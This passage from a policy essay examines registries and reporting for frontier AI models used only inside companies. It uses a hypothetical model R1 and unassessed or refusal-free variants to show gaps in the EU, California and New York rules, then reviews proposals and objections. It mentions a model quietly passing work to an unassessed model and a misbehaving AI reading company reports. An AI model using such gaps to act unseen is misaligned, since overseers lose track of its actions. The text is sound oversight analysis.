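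Records of who uses a model contain little detail, especially when the user is another model. Suppose an engineer asks R1 to check some training data, and R1 uses the testers' interface to pass part of the job to H, which nobody has assessed for that work. The log might show the engineer's account, the testing team's account or neither. The Code requires signatories to authorise software as well as people, but not to record which model called which, or why.

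Developers that haven't signed the Code have even fewer duties. Meta, for example, doesn't have to keep the storage registry or write a Model Report in the Code's format. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that also hadn't signed would have to give California little more than incident reports on a frontier model it used only internally.

Finally, no rule requires a record of what ultimately happens to a checkpoint. Suppose P disappears from the storage registry on 1 November 2027. An official with an older copy of the registry could see that the entry was gone, but not whether the company had deleted P, moved it to an unlisted machine, or lost it.

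### Proposals for fuller records

Researchers have proposed ways to close several of these gaps, but most want better reports on internal use rather than a list of checkpoints.

#### Documents before internal use begins

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) made one of the first detailed proposals for overseeing internal use, before any of the three sets of rules was final. It suggests that a team of staff test a model before internal use, set technical limits on access and write up the results. A separate board, made up of outside experts or possibly government officials, would read that report, decide whether staff may use the model, and write a policy stating which people and AI systems may use it and for what purposes.

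The company would also write a system card by the time internal use begins. It would give the card to relevant staff and selected government agencies. The board would have usage logs and audit trails to check whether people followed the policy.

For R1, this would bring the main documents forward from 1 September to 1 March. It would fill the fields for users, tests and safeguards, and it addresses the case in which R1 calls H. It would record less about parentage and the location of copies. It is also voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies see a benefit. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer help with security or energy supply in return.

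#### Logs of every change

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper set out a range of options without endorsing any one. The most relevant is continuous logging, in which a company keeps auditable records of each modification, evaluation and incident. A stronger version adds periodic inspections. A log of modifications would record the three variants of R1 and, almost automatically, the parent of each.

They also suggest changing what triggers a duty. A regulator could consider how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. That would cover S, but the regulator would have to trust the company's description. Alternatively, the regulator could set a numerical threshold, such as the total computing a company has used to run a model. This is easier to check but might miss a dangerous model that staff use sparingly, such as H.

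#### Regular disclosures about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of questions about models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The questions are meant to cover models that the public can also use. A company would answer them every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

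Some of the questions match registry fields quite well. Companies would explain how each internal model relates to their public ones, for example whether it belongs to the same family, and roughly how many employees have access to it and how senior they are. Other questions go beyond the registry, such as how long models typically run without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

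The four top-priority questions cover the behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from public ones, what safeguards exist, and how much of the training pipeline humans review. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of internal deployments and how long each had been active, but judged this less important. That ranking is reasonable for a regulator with time to read only a few pages, but less helpful to an investigator, who usually needs to know which models were running before asking how well the company monitored them.

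#### A single report for all three regimes

The guide by Delaney and colleagues, also from April 2026, is the easiest to apply because it is meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU at once. A company works through three questions:

1. Does the internal system pose a higher risk than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or learned in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out?
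2. If so, does it undermine the company's existing argument that internal use is safe? A company with no such argument has to answer yes. It then updates the regulator within 14 days.
3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? If they have, the company sends a routine one.

If R1 is more capable than anything the company has released, a full report would be due around 15 March 2027, 16 days before the first state summary and more than five months before the Model Report. H would also qualify, because it has no refusals. Once R2 is on the market, R1 would probably no longer qualify, but H still would. The guide recommends at least a brief report on any model above California's computing threshold, so R1 would still be reported.

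This is a sensible way to direct a regulator's attention. Since it depends on relative risk, it could also cover a model like S if S turned out to be more dangerous than the company's public products. But it wouldn't produce a history of R1 after September, when someone might be trying to find out what R1 had done to R2's training.

#### A government registry

An older proposal comes closer to a registry in the ordinary sense. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep databases of frontier models, with entries on size, compute, training data, security and test results. Developers would group models into families and check their entries twice a year.

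Internal models would mostly escape this too, because developers would register a model before *public* deployment. Part of the enforcement also relies on customers, who would have to check that a model is registered before using it, and R1 has no customers. A government could instead require registration when internal use begins, but it would then have to rely more on fines, inspections and whistleblowers.

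Outsiders can't easily check a report about models they can't see. All of these proposals share this weakness, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge it in theirs. A registry would help somewhat, because an evaluator working inside the company could pick an entry and compare its hash with that of the file on the server. But it wouldn't reveal a model that the company had left out.

### Objections to a fuller registry

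#### Cost

McKernon and colleagues warn that heavy reporting could slow development and burden small firms most. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of their proposal to come at the start, when a company builds an inventory of its internal models and reconciles it with other records. They expect later reports to be fairly cheap, though they didn't study the costs in detail.

The basic entries should be easy to produce. A machine that reads 1 gigabyte per second can calculate the hash of a 2-terabyte checkpoint in about 33 minutes. Hashing 10,000 such checkpoints would take one machine about 231 days, or 33 machines about a week, and a company could calculate each hash automatically as it saves the file.

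Testing takes the most time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods, so testing the 30 checkpoints saved during R1's training one after another would take at least 600 business days. A registry should therefore record which tests the company ran on each checkpoint and accept "none" as an answer. Recording "none" stops anyone from assuming that a result for the final R1 also applies to a checkpoint from January.

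#### Trade secrets

A registry would show a company's research direction. An entry for a new base model would reveal a large training run long before any release. Charnock and colleagues note that rivals could speed up their own research if they saw a company shift computing power towards internal use. They suggest telling regulators first and the public after a delay, and replacing exact computing figures with normalised ones. Kwon and Casper add that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already handle confidential information of this kind.

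These replies are strong arguments against publishing the registry. They are weaker arguments against sending all of it to a government office, though the office could leak it. But the company could keep the registry itself and show officials the entries they need. Competitors would learn nothing from an in-house list, so trade secrecy is a weak reason not to have one.

#### The security risk of a central list

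A full registry would help a thief even more than the storage registry would, because it would also show which versions refuse nothing and are therefore worth stealing first. In their guide, Delaney and colleagues address a similar danger by putting information about access controls and monitoring in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit it. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read what a company reports.

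Signatories already have to keep the most sensitive part, the list of locations, so the added risk comes mainly from combining it with the other parts. A company can reduce that risk by storing the parts separately and linking them only through the hash. The security team would hold the locations, the testers the results, and a few people could combine them. R1 should have no access to any of it, which takes some care when R1 writes the company's infrastructure code.

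A government copy could leave out locations. There is also some precedent for governments holding dangerous lists. McKernon and colleagues describe a US federal database of the organisations that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including who has access to them.

#### The number of checkpoints

A long training run can produce thousands of checkpoints, most of which nobody will ever use. Listing them all could make the few that matter hard to find. Of these papers, the one by Delaney and colleagues comes closest to addressing this problem. It would let a company with several similar models report on the riskiest one and explain why the conclusions extend to the others.

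That solves the problem for the report's reader, but the company still has to know what the other models are before it can say which is riskiest. A more complete solution is to keep entries of different lengths. Software could give every checkpoint a one-line entry with its hash, parent, date and location, and add the deletion date when the file is deleted. Staff would fill in the users, purposes, tests and safeguards only once someone tests a checkpoint, uses it for work or sends it outside the company. Perhaps two or three of the 30 checkpoints from R1's training would need the longer entry, including the January checkpoint that the security team tested by mistake.
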